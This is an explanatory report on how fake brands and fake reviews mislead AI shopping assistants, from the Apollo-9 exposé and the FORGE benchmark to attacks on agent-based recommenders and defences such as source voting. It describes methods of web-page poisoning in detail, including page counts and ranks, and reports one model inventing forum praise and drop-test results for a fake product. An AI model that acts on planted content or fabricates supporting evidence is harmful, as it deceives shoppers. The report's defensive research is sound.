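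*Paying to Know* (2026) argues that trustworthy product information will remain scarce even when agents can compare products easily. It proposes that agents make tiny payments for verified data that a seller or outside reviewer has chosen to offer. But agents may not look for better information when it costs something. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a McGill University experiment in which eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and inspecting product details had a cost. Checking whether 10,000 people really bought a pair of headphones would usually take more effort than inspecting product details.

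## Fake brands in AI recommendations: the 2026 Chinese exposé and the FORGE benchmark

A false sales figure can lead an AI shopper to choose a slightly worse product. In March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed that AI assistants would also recommend a product that didn't exist. The FORGE benchmark has since measured how often 12 language models make this mistake when someone has altered the web pages they read.

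### The Apollo-9 wristband

CCTV broadcasts a programme on consumer rights every 15 March. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes how, for the 2026 edition, an industry insider bought software called Liqing GEO and used it to promote an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The software wrote more than a dozen articles with made-up user feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared.

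Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The model repeated absurd features from the articles, such as "quantum entanglement" sensing, and concluded that the wristband suited older people. The model's source was an article posted that morning, according to CCTV's account, reprinted in 环球网's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* (2026).

Getting the wristband recommended took longer. The program posted 11 more articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and one user review. When the insider then asked for smart health wristbands without naming any, two models listed the Apollo-9 near the top. CCTV didn't name the models or say how many the insider had asked, so the demonstration provides no success rate.

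The FORGE paper says the exposé showed that a fake brand could reach the top recommendations within hours, but the two-hour result came from a question that already named the product. A search for "Apollo-9" could find only what the insider had written, while a general search for wristbands also finds pages about real competitors.

The insider advised planting many articles of different kinds so that the sources a model compares would agree. Some sellers therefore still need many texts and accounts, as in a classic shilling attack. A boiler maker in Qingdao bought a six-month package from a firm that posted AI-written articles through thousands of accounts, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). During those six months, the boiler maker came first when users asked various assistants for boiler brands.

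The operator of Liqing GEO, surnamed Li, told CCTV that some clients wanted false content about their competitors, which would be a nuke attack. Li also said websites charge tens of yuan to publish an article. At 50 yuan each, the 11 articles would cost about $80, roughly as much as four paid reviews of the $25 Amazon product in the earlier example.

### The trade after the broadcast

The Star reported that some users still received recommendations for the Apollo-9 a day after the programme, though most chatbots later identified it as fake. This was probably because news coverage of the hoax gave the chatbots new pages about the wristband to draw on. They would have no such coverage for a fake brand that journalists had not exposed.

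The exposé didn't end the trade. In June, the Beijing newspaper report *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (北京青年报, 2026) found that firms had given their services new names, such as "source management". Many of their customers were small or new brands, and sellers of health products and cosmetics were especially willing to pay because their margins are high. High margins also made fake reviews more profitable on Amazon.

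Sellers charged from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) to several thousand yuan, according to *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu. They offered screenshots as proof of success. But AI answers change with the model, the wording of the question and the account, so a screenshot doesn't show how often shoppers will see the brand.

A district regulator in Beijing fined one such firm, Baifu, 50,000 yuan, or about $7,300. According to 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026), Baifu used AI tools to turn a client's material into articles and paid media brokers to place them across the web. Its contracts promised a place among the first three or five results in AI answers. It didn't check whether the articles were true, and it had invented a 49% market share for itself. Shenzhen's regulator also imposed a 50,000 yuan fine on a small firm that had mass-produced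 false rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026).

China had no law specifically on GEO when CCTV broadcast the programme, but two competition-law scholars, 陈 and 朱 (2026), argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that existing law already covers invented rankings and reviews. A regulator can punish false advertising without proving that an AI model used it. Proving that it changed an assistant's answers is harder and would require repeated tests over time. The scholars also warn that deleting the original article leaves copies on other sites, which assistants may keep citing. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that voluntary Chinese standards now cover GEO contracts, pricing and manipulation.

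### How FORGE works

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* introduced FORGE, short for Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments. Planting fake brands on the live web would mislead real shoppers, so the researchers altered saved copies of web pages instead.

1. They wrote requests in Chinese for 225 types of product and service, such as the five phones most worth buying. In April 2026, they ran a web search for each request and saved the first ten usable pages.
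2. On each of the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. The page kept its address, its position and the rest of its text.
3. A model received the ten pages and made its recommendations. The researchers counted it as fooled if the fake brand appeared in the answer.

Testing twelve models on 225 requests gave 2,700 cases. The fake brand appeared in 1,154 of them, a fooled rate of 42.7%. It was the first recommendation in 57% of those answers and among the first three in 84%. In 275 control cases, the models received the original pages and never named a fake brand.

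Replacing a name is a fairly mild attack. On a third of the requests, the researchers also tried adding a promotional paragraph while leaving the real brands in place, and replacing the entire page with an AI-written review. The fooled rate was 25% for the added paragraph, 38% for the changed name and 78% for the full review. Programs like Liqing GEO write complete reviews, so the main results may understate what a seller can achieve once its pages reach the top of the search results.

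### Which models and products were most vulnerable

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake brand least often, in 13.3% of cases, and Ministral 3, a small model that anyone can download, did so most often, in 73.8%. A more capable model wasn't necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brand in 40.4% of cases, about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash.

Results also depended on language. When the researchers repeated the test with English pages about smartphones, skincare and San Francisco restaurants, Gemini 3 Flash's fooled rate was 60%, compared with 22% in the matching Chinese categories. All the models tested date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the figures don't show how current assistants would perform. The newer models' better resistance to planted instructions wouldn't necessarily help, because the altered pages contain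 no instructions.

The fooled rate varied widely by product type. The table gives the average for some of the 15 categories, and the range across the 12 models.

| Category | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | 81.7% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Personal services | 60.6% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Supplements | 60.0% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Skincare | 56.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Hotels | 31.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
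| Home appliances | 30.0% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Phones and PCs | 22.8% | 6.7% | 60.0% |

Each model received only 15 requests per category, so a single answer changes its rate by 6.7 percentage points. But the English test put the three categories in the same order as the Chinese one: 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants.

### Brand knowledge

The researchers suspected that models resist fake brands when they already know the real ones. To test this, they asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages and compared the brands that each pair of models named:

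$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here A and B are the two models' lists. If each model lists five brands and three are the same, the lists together contain seven different brands, and J is 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with more agreement had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65. Models tend to list the same phone makers but not the same Shenzhen restaurants.

The pages may partly explain this pattern. The ten pages for a typical restaurant request featured about nine different main brands, compared with about seven for phones and PCs. After the attack, the fake restaurant was the main brand on three pages, while nearly every real restaurant was the main brand on only one. A model that gives weight to agreement between sources could reasonably recommend the fake. In the four models with the necessary data, the number of real brands in the pages predicted the fooled rate better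 than the models' brand knowledge did.

Like the films with few ratings in the MovieLens experiments, the fake restaurant had little honest support to compete with. In FORGE, however, no restaurant in the category has much support, so a fake can displace even an established one.

### The number and position of altered pages

The researchers measured the effect of each additional page by testing the six downloadable models on 45 requests for digital products, which were among the hardest categories to manipulate.

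| Altered pages out of ten | Average fooled rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the top result) | 13% | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 78% |
| 7 | 62% | 36% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 44% | 100% |

One altered page at the top of the results led the two weakest models to recommend a fake brand in 27% of cases, but the other four did so in only 2% to 11%. The paper's title therefore describes the weakest models best. The researchers didn't run this test on the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or on restaurants, where one page might have a larger effect.

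The same page had little effect at ranks 2 to 10, where the average fooled rate was between 1% and 4%, although at rank 3 it still misled the two weakest models in 11% and 13% of cases. In the ETH Zurich experiments, by contrast, planted instructions worked best on the last page the model read.

Altered pages at ranks 2 and 3 had almost no effect on their own, but when they supported an altered top result, the average rose from 13% to 36%. This fits the insider's advice to plant several articles that agree with one another.

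### Reasoning and invented evidence

In a test, two models appeared more likely to be fooled by a fake when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3.5-9B's fooled rate rose from 38.7% without reasoning to 56.9% with it, and GLM-4.6V-Flash's rose from 71.6% to 80.4%.

The true effect may be smaller. In the main test, the same models were fooled on only 45.8% and 73.3% of the same 225 requests, so part of the difference could come from variation between runs.

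Models also tended to reason at greater length when they mentioned the fake brand without recommending it. In 307 such cases from the six downloadable models, the reasoning typically ran to about 8,000 characters, compared with about 1,400 when models recommended the brand. Longer reasoning may have helped models identify the fake, or models that already treated the brand as suspect may have written more.

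Models also invented evidence for the fake brands. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technology forums often recommended a fake brand of screen protector and that the protector had survived drop tests. None of the altered pages contained these claims. An assistant can therefore make a fake product sound better than the seller did.

### Getting a page to the top of the results

FORGE assumes that the seller's page has already reached the model. To estimate how hard that is, the researchers checked who could write on the pages in their search results. At rank 1, 52.4% of the pages were on forums, blogs and other sites where anyone with an account can post. The share fell to 25.3% at rank 2 and 18.7% at ranks 4 to 10. These are minimum figures, because the researchers counted unfamiliar sites as commercial.

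The most influential position is thus often on a site where posting is free or cheap. But a new post has to outrank every other page to reach it, and the researchers didn't measure how often one does. Their figures also come from one search service's Chinese results. In the English-language audit described earlier, most of the domains ChatGPT displayed were editorial or review sites, where a seller can't simply post.

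A test on the live web suggests that the success of planted content depends on how much competition it faces from other pages. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly did not appear. A new concept, like the name "Apollo-9", has no other pages to compete with.

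Fake online stores have also appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, according to security researchers cited in iTech Post's *How Scammers Are Manipulating ChatGPT Shopping Results to Promote Fake Online Stores* (2026). The scammers reportedly used expired or hacked web addresses that search systems already trusted. The article names no stores and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

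Search services can try to remove planted pages before a model reads them. On 17 October, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced a search service that it said filters out GEO manipulation. 寻空 (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter doesn't show that it can recognise every manipulation.

### Four defences tested on FORGE

The simplest defence in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* was a scepticism prompt. The prompt instructed the model to doubt unfamiliar brands without support from several independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out. The table shows the fooled rate with and without this prompt when the top three pages were altered.

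| Model | Ordinary prompt | Scepticism prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 | 74% | 73% |

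On average, the prompt raised the fooled rate by 10.5 points. The researchers suggest that it drew the models' attention to a brand they would otherwise have ignored. The prompt's wording may also have helped the fake brand, which appeared on three pages and so seemed to have the required support.

Some of the increase may come from answers that warn against the fake brand, because the benchmark counts any answer that contains the brand's name. The researchers found almost no such warnings in the main test, but they report no similar check for the scepticism prompt, which may make them more likely.

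The prior filter deletes any recommended brand that the model doesn't also name when it has no pages to read. It removed the fake brand in 95% of cases, but also deleted 68% of the real recommendations. The filter would also block every honest new company that the model hadn't learned about, and would make the search largely pointless.

The agreement filter keeps a brand only if it appears on at least four of the ten pages. It removed the fake in 90% of cases, but it also removed 63% of the real recommendations. The threshold worked because the researchers had planted the fake on exactly three pages. With a threshold of three, the filter caught almost none of the fakes and still removed 49% of the real recommendations. A seller could try to get past a threshold of four by planting the fake on one more page.

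Credibility re-ranking reorders the pages before the model reads them, putting editorial sites first, shops and marketplaces next, and user-written sites last. On the six downloadable models, this lowered the fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1% without deleting any recommendations. It prevented 219 fake recommendations but caused 106 new ones, a net reduction of 17%.

The new errors arose partly because FORGE altered the top three pages regardless of the type of site. Re-ranking could then move an altered editorial page up to first place. It might therefore work better against sellers who can post only on forums and blogs than against a firm like Baifu that pays brokers to place its articles on media sites.

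## Defences for an assistant that reads reviews

An assistant that summarises a product's reviews has more data to examine than one that reads ten web pages. A product may have hundreds of reviews, each from an account with a history, and most of the older defences examine those histories. Suppose the assistant has to summarise the reviews of a kettle and compare it with other kettles, and the seller has just bought 20 fake five-star reviews.

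### What 20 fake reviews do to a rating

Genuine customers gave the kettle 3.8 stars on average. With n genuine reviews at full weight and f fake ones at weight w, the new average is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{3.8\,n + 5wf}{n + wf}$$

| | 200 genuine reviews | 10 genuine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 20 fakes at full weight | 3.91 | 4.60 |
| 20 fakes at weight 0.1 | 3.81 | 4.00 |

The new kettle's rating goes from mediocre to excellent, while the established kettle gains only 0.11 stars. Even that small gain could be worthwhile, since a tenth of a star offset a price difference of at least 28% for the AI shoppers in the ACES shop.

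In the last row, the assistant gives a weight of 0.1 to reviews from accounts that haven't yet proved reliable, assuming that only the fakes come from such accounts. If five of the ten genuine reviewers were also unproven, the average would be 4.12 instead of 4.00. If all ten were, it would be 4.60 again, because equal weights cancel out. The seller could also bring the average back to 4.60 by paying people with long review histories, as the sellers on Facebook did.

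The assistant could use the median, the middle rating, instead of the average. If the genuine median is 4, adding 20 fakes to 200 genuine reviews will usually not change it. But once the fakes are in the majority, as they are for the new kettle, the median is 5. A median of whole stars is also too coarse for comparing products, because most would score 4 or 5.

### How summaries amplify fake reviews

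*AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) examines the summaries that Amazon displays above its customer reviews. Amazon's software first finds keywords that many reviews mention. It ignores reviews that mention none of these keywords and checks whether the rest are positive or negative about each keyword they mention. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph.

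This process favours fake reviews because paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits, while real customers describe their own varied experiences. Zhai and Ching tested this on an archive of Amazon reviews. They counted a five-star review as fake if earlier research had identified the seller as a buyer of fake reviews and the writer as a fake reviewer. The fakes averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the other reviews, and resembled one another more closely. When they grouped the reviews by theme, 50.35% of the fakes fell into a common theme, compared with 41.74% of the others.

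Each fake thus counted about 1.2 times as much as another review. At that rate, the 20 fakes' share of the reviews behind the summary would rise from 9.1% to 10.8% for the established kettle and from 67% to 71% for the new one. The number of fakes matters much more than this extra weight.

Zhai and Ching also collected Amazon's own summaries for 16,921 products in September 2025. They used grades from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, to identify suspicious products. GPT-4.1 estimated the star rating a shopper would expect from each summary. Among products that Amazon didn't sell itself, the estimate was about 0.09 to 0.10 stars higher for suspicious products than for others with similar ratings on the same page of search results.

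In a separate comparison, summaries were also more positive for other sellers' products than for those Amazon sold itself, but the difference disappeared among products over $100. Zhai and Ching take its disappearance as evidence that fake reviews caused the difference, because sellers who refund reviewers pay more for each review of an expensive product.

They also found that suspicious products sold better after Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, with their sales rank numbers falling by about 17% to 20% relative to other products. This result is less secure because RateBud's grades depend partly on how fast reviews arrive, so a product might have got a poor grade because it started selling quickly. The grades also depend on the wording of reviews, which could explain part of the difference in the summaries.

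Summaries can be too positive even without manipulation. *Soft Deception by Design* compared AI summaries for 905 hotels with about 96,000 customer reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the summaries scored 0.94 and the reviews averaged 0.71. The scoring method adds up emotional words, so a long, mostly positive paragraph can score close to 1 even if it mentions complaints.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a study in which chatbots changed the sentiment of what they summarised in about 26% of cases, tending to make it more positive. About 10% of the summaries gave too much weight to the opening lines. A seller could exploit this by asking paid reviewers to put their praise first and a minor complaint last, which would also make the review look more balanced.

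Zhai and Ching warn that a more accurate summariser would make the bias worse, because it would reproduce the common themes in fake reviews more faithfully. The assistant therefore has to remove these reviews or give them less weight before summarising.

### What each kind of assistant can check

A retailer and an outside company can draw on different records.

| Information | Retailer's assistant | Outside assistant |
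|---|---|---|
| Text and stars of each review | Yes | Often, from public pages |
| A reviewer's other reviews | Yes | Sometimes, from public pages |
| Whether the reviewer bought the product | Yes | Only if the page displays a label |
| Returns and complaints | Yes | Only what the merchant or customers disclose |
| Reviews on other sites | From public pages | From public pages |

"Yes" means the retailer has the information, whether or not its assistant uses it. In the process Zhai and Ching describe, Amazon doesn't weight reviews by the reviewer's history.

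Outside companies also receive files from merchants. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* lists nine basic facts for merchants to supply about each item, including its title, description, seller and price. Review data is optional. According to a July 2026 list of changes from Lengow, whose software prepares such files, OpenAI's specification no longer has a field for raw review data but still has fields for the star rating and number of reviews.

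If a new kettle had a rating of 4.6 from 30 reviews, 20 of them fake, ChatGPT would receive the rating and the number of reviews. These two numbers can't show that any of the reviews are fake, so ChatGPT would have to rely on public reviews, which are unverified, according to OpenAI's *Using shopping research in ChatGPT*.

Meta's *Product Review Feed Schema*, updated in March 2026 for its Shops service, is for individual reviews and requires the store's name and an identifier for each one. The identifier could help Meta trace a suspicious review, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer bought anything.

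### Account statistics and shared reviewers

The DePaul statistics and the network of shared reviewers can work unchanged for an assistant, because a retailer can apply them before the language model receives the reviews. If a detector removed 15 of the 20 fakes and no genuine reviews, the new kettle's rating would drop from 4.60 to 4.20, and the established kettle's from 3.91 to 3.83. A few missed fakes can therefore still considerably distort a comparison of new products.

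An outside assistant usually lacks the records needed for statistical detection, but it can check public reviews for products that share reviewers. This network method also has stronger evidence behind it, because researchers tested it on real buyers of fake reviews rather than on simulated attacks.

Sellers would respond by making each account look more natural. The language-model agents that Gu and colleagues used varied the number of items they rated, which removes one of the simplest clues. Sellers would find the network method harder to evade.

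An outside assistant could also ignore recent reviews and rely on the retailer to remove some of the fakes. Half of the reviews that Amazon deleted in the Facebook study were gone within 53 days. An assistant that ignored reviews newer than that, and checked the page again before each answer, would avoid many of them. This benefit is inferred from the deletion times. The assistant would also have no reviews to use for a product launched last month.

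### Detecting compromised agents in a recommender system

Some experimental recommender systems give every user and every item its own language-model agent. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six attacks and four defences on one of these systems, AgentCF. The researchers work at Amazon and the University of Oxford, but they ran the tests on public MovieLens data, not on Amazon's own recommender system.

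In AgentCF, users and films each have an agent that keeps a memory in ordinary sentences. A user's agent compares films and updates its notes on that person's tastes, and the films' agents update their descriptions. False text can therefore pass from a film's description into a user's memory, and from there into the descriptions of other films.

Two of the attacks spread unwanted content, two extracted private information and two did both. In the main tests, the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents. In an attack called NetSafe, these agents promoted an unusual idea, such as the genre "Letterist cinema". The researchers measured how many of the other agents had the idea in their memories.

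The defence G-Safeguard resembles the older detectors. It uses a neural network trained on labelled attacks to identify suspicious agents from who communicates with whom and what their memories contain, then cuts those agents' outgoing links. The table shows the share of honest agents that picked up the planted idea, by the number of films each user's agent considered at a time.

| Films considered | Users, no defence | Users, G-Safeguard | Items, no defence | Items, G-Safeguard |
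|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6% | 3.3% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 5.9% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 30.3% | 5.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

G-Safeguard protected users' memories well but left about half or more of the honest items contaminated. This is a serious weakness for a shop, where other shoppers' agents read the item agents' memories as product descriptions. BlindGuard, which needs no labelled examples of attacks, gave items little protection except when there were many users per film.

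T-Guard limits the memory updates of agents that may have received planted content. Another attack, TOMA, targets items linked to many users. In tests against TOMA where each user's agent considered three films, T-Guard reduced contamination from 68.4% to 32.9% among users and from 81.6% to 50.0% among items.

Hu and colleagues also found that attacks that changed individual words in an item's text had much less effect than attacks that planted a new idea. This is because the agents rewrite their memories in ordinary language, which corrects odd wording but keeps the meaning. In the earlier experiment on product titles, correcting the text also worked better against typing errors than against substituted words. A shop that paraphrases its reviews before summarising them would probably reduce the trick wording but keep the false praise.

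These defences need the agents' memories and records of their contacts, so only the company that runs all the agents can use them. The evidence for them is also limited. The tests covered 100 users in one dataset, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defences. The researchers measured whether planted text spread, but not whether any film was recommended more often or whether the defences made recommendations worse.

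### Weighting by verified purchase

A retailer can check its orders before it counts a review, and an outside assistant can look for a label such as "Verified Purchase". Sellers can get round either check by refunding the reviewer, as they did on Amazon.

The check still makes fake reviews more expensive. For the $25 product in the earlier example, each refunded review cost the seller $19.37, so 20 of them would cost about $387. If sellers could post reviews without a purchase, they could generate all 20 with a language model for almost nothing. The gap in negative reviews between TripAdvisor and Expedia also suggests that people cheat less when they have to pay for a booking first.

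Zhai and Ching's results suggest that the check protects expensive products better. If all costs rose in proportion to the price, 20 refunded reviews of a $200 product would cost the seller about $3,100. But the seller would also earn more from each sale, and the price cancels out in He and colleagues' break-even formula. A high price should therefore deter sellers mainly when the product sells too few units to recover the cost, or when sellers can't afford to pay in advance.

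An assistant should give verified reviews more weight than unverified ones, but if every verified review had full weight, 20 fake verified reviews would still raise the new kettle's rating to 4.60.

### Influence caps fed by returns and complaints

A shop could use returns and complaints in place of the later ratings that Resnick and Sami's influence limiter needs. If buyers often return products that a reviewer praised, the shop would reduce that reviewer's influence.

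Their proof doesn't automatically cover this version. People return clothes that don't fit and keep poor products because returning them is too much trouble. Results also arrive late. Half the campaigns in the Facebook study lasted six days or less, so a campaign could end before many buyers had returned anything.

The shop can limit the damage in the meantime by capping the combined weight of all unproven accounts. Suppose they can never supply more than 10% of the total. The new kettle's rating would then be at most

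$$0.9 \times 3.8 + 0.1 \times 5 = 3.92$$

A group cap withstands a large attack better than a fixed weight for each account. With 200 fakes at a weight of 0.1 each, the new kettle's rating would return to 4.60. Under the group cap, it would stay at 3.92 however many fake accounts the seller opened. But the cap needs some proven reviewers to make up the other 90%, and it would give honest newcomers little influence.

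As with the original limiter, a seller could earn trust with honest reviews and misuse it later. A seller could also attack a competitor by buying the competitor's products and returning them with complaints. This would cost little if the shop paid for return postage, so the shop should count only one return per customer and look for groups of accounts that make such returns together.

An outside assistant can't link returns to individual reviewers. According to commercetools' *Performance and compliance*, a guide for merchants who send data to OpenAI, the return rate is optional and merchants calculate it themselves. A dishonest seller could leave it out or understate it.

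### Trusted first reviews for new products

Lam and Riedl suggested getting the first ratings of a new item from critics or trusted volunteers. Suppose ten trusted people review the new kettle and also give it an average of 3.8. With the ten genuine customers and 20 fakes at full weight, its rating would be 4.40, still far too high. If the fakes had a weight of 0.1, the trusted reviews would reduce the rating from 4.00 to 3.91. Trusted reviews therefore work best when reviews from unproven accounts also carry less weight.

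Trusted reviewers also give the assistant real information to summarise. Ten people who have used a kettle may mention that it leaks, while paid reviewers who never opened the box can't describe the kettle accurately. If the assistant shows the trusted reviews separately, 20 fake ones can't outweigh them.

A retailer can choose and pay its own testers, but testing every new product would be expensive. An outside assistant can use professional reviews, though these cover far more phones than kettles. Sellers would try to send testers unusually good samples, bribe them, imitate professional sites, or place articles in the media through brokers, as Baifu did. Lam and Riedl proposed trusted first ratings but didn't test them, so we can only infer that they would benefit an AI summary.

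### Comparing independent sources

An outside assistant may have an advantage because it can compare competing sites. Suppose one shop gives the new kettle 4.6, another gives it 3.8 and a testing organisation gives it 3.7. The median stays at 3.8 however many fake reviews the seller adds to the first shop. To change the result much, the seller has to corrupt a second source.

This protection depends on the sources being independent. Eleven articles about the Apollo-9 wristband all came from one program, and two shops may display the same reviews. Meta's review schema has a field for the aggregator that a store uses to manage its reviews. An assistant could use this field to avoid counting one review twice, but the field is optional.

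*How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) explains that Yelp and TripAdvisor post public alerts when they catch a business trying to manipulate its reviews. An outside assistant could read these alerts and give less weight to the site's rating of that business. The absence of an alert is only weak evidence that a business's reviews are honest, because the site may not have caught the manipulation.

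The agreement filter in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, which required several sources to agree, also removed many real recommendations. An assistant could instead keep a product supported by only one site and tell the shopper so.

### Reading each source separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the voting idea behind PORE to text. Its method, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved pages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted page can change only its own group's answer.

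Suppose an assistant reads ten pages separately and takes one vote from each for kettle A, B or C. A seller plants one page for B, which pushes one genuine page out of the search results. The nine remaining genuine pages give A five votes, B three and C one. The planted page brings B to four, so A still wins.

If the seller plants two pages, eight genuine ones remain. Suppose they give A four votes, B three and C one. The planted pages raise B to five, and B wins. In general, a planted page can add one vote, so the winner is safe if

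$$V_1 - V_2 > k'$$

where V₁ and V₂ are the winner's and runner-up's votes from the remaining genuine pages and k′ is the number of planted pages. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Simple voting doesn't work for free text, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough of the answers, and has the model write a new answer from those keywords alone. Another version combines the next-word probabilities that the model computes from each page separately.

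The table shows results for the language model Llama 2 when given ten pages. The guaranteed score holds even if one page is malicious, whatever its content. The last two columns show how often an instruction planted in one page made the model give the attacker's answer. RobustRAG used simple voting for the multiple-choice questions and the keyword version for the rest.

| Task | Normal score: ordinary | Normal score: RobustRAG | Guaranteed score | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: RobustRAG |
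|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% | 97% | 12% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% | 93% | 10% |
| Biographies, out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 98% | 0% |

The defence hardly affected the accuracy of short answers, but it made the biographies worse because keywords lose much of the detail. A review summary is more like a biography than a short answer. The version that combines probabilities lost only about one point on the biographies, but its guaranteed score was lower, at 38.8.

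In tests with another model, Mistral, answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as usual. The guarantee weakened as the number of malicious pages grew and disappeared when five of the ten pages were malicious. Because the models are old and each question set had only 100 questions, the guarantee is more informative than the exact scores.

Xiang and colleagues didn't test their method on product reviews, and it has some problems when applied to the two kettles. Reading all 220 reviews of the established kettle separately would take many calls to the model. Putting them into 22 groups of ten would reduce the number of calls, but the 20 fakes could each end up in a different group, so 9% of the reviews would contaminate 91% of the groups.

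The keyword version would protect complaints better than it would block false praise. In the short-answer tests, a keyword was kept if it appeared in at least three answers, or in at least 20% of them if that was fewer. If three genuine reviewers say the new kettle leaks, the 20 fake reviews can't remove "leaks" from the list, but they can easily add "silent". The model then receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so its summary can't show which opinion is more common. A shopping assistant would need to keep the counts.

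Voting also needs a question on which honest sources tend to agree. In FORGE's restaurant requests, the fake restaurant would have had three votes and nearly all the real ones just one each, so reading the pages separately and taking a vote would have selected the fake one. Voting should work better for a factual question, such as whether a kettle switches itself off.

Newer methods still face these limits. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) groups defences by the stage at which they act: retrieval, re-ranking, generation or traceback. RobustRAG acts at the generation stage, so it can't keep planted pages out of the search results. *RAGSentinel* (2026) presents a newer method that also offers a guarantee, and compares it with several others, including AstuteRAG, which checks retrieved text against what the model learned in training. That check would help little with a new kettle,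 because the training data would contain nothing about it.

### Which defences carry over

The table rates how well each method transfers to an assistant that reads reviews, not whether it stops every fake. "Fully" means the method can use the same kind of data in the same way as before. The ratings are inferences from the evidence in the last column.

| Defence | Retailer's assistant | Outside assistant | Evidence |
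|---|---|---|---|
| Account statistics | Fully | Not at all without the site's records | Tested on simulated rating attacks |
| Shared-reviewer networks | Fully | Partly, using public reviews | Tested on known buyers of fake reviews |
| Verified purchase | Fully, but refunds get round it | Partly, where a label is visible | Observed on Amazon and hotel sites |
| Influence caps | Partly, using returns and complaints | Not at all for individual reviewers | Proved for later ratings, not for returns |
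| Trusted first reviews | Fully, but at a cost | Partly, where professional reviews exist | Proposed for recommender systems |
| Independent sources | Partly | Partly | Agreement filters tested on web pages, with many real products lost |
| Separate reading and voting | Partly | Partly | Proved, and tested on questions and biographies |
| Detecting compromised agents | Partly, if the shop uses such agents | Not at all | Tested with 100 MovieLens users |
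| Median rating | Partly, while fakes are a minority | Partly, if individual ratings are available | Follows from the arithmetic |
| Switching to an item-item algorithm | Not at all | Not at all | Tested only on collaborative filtering |
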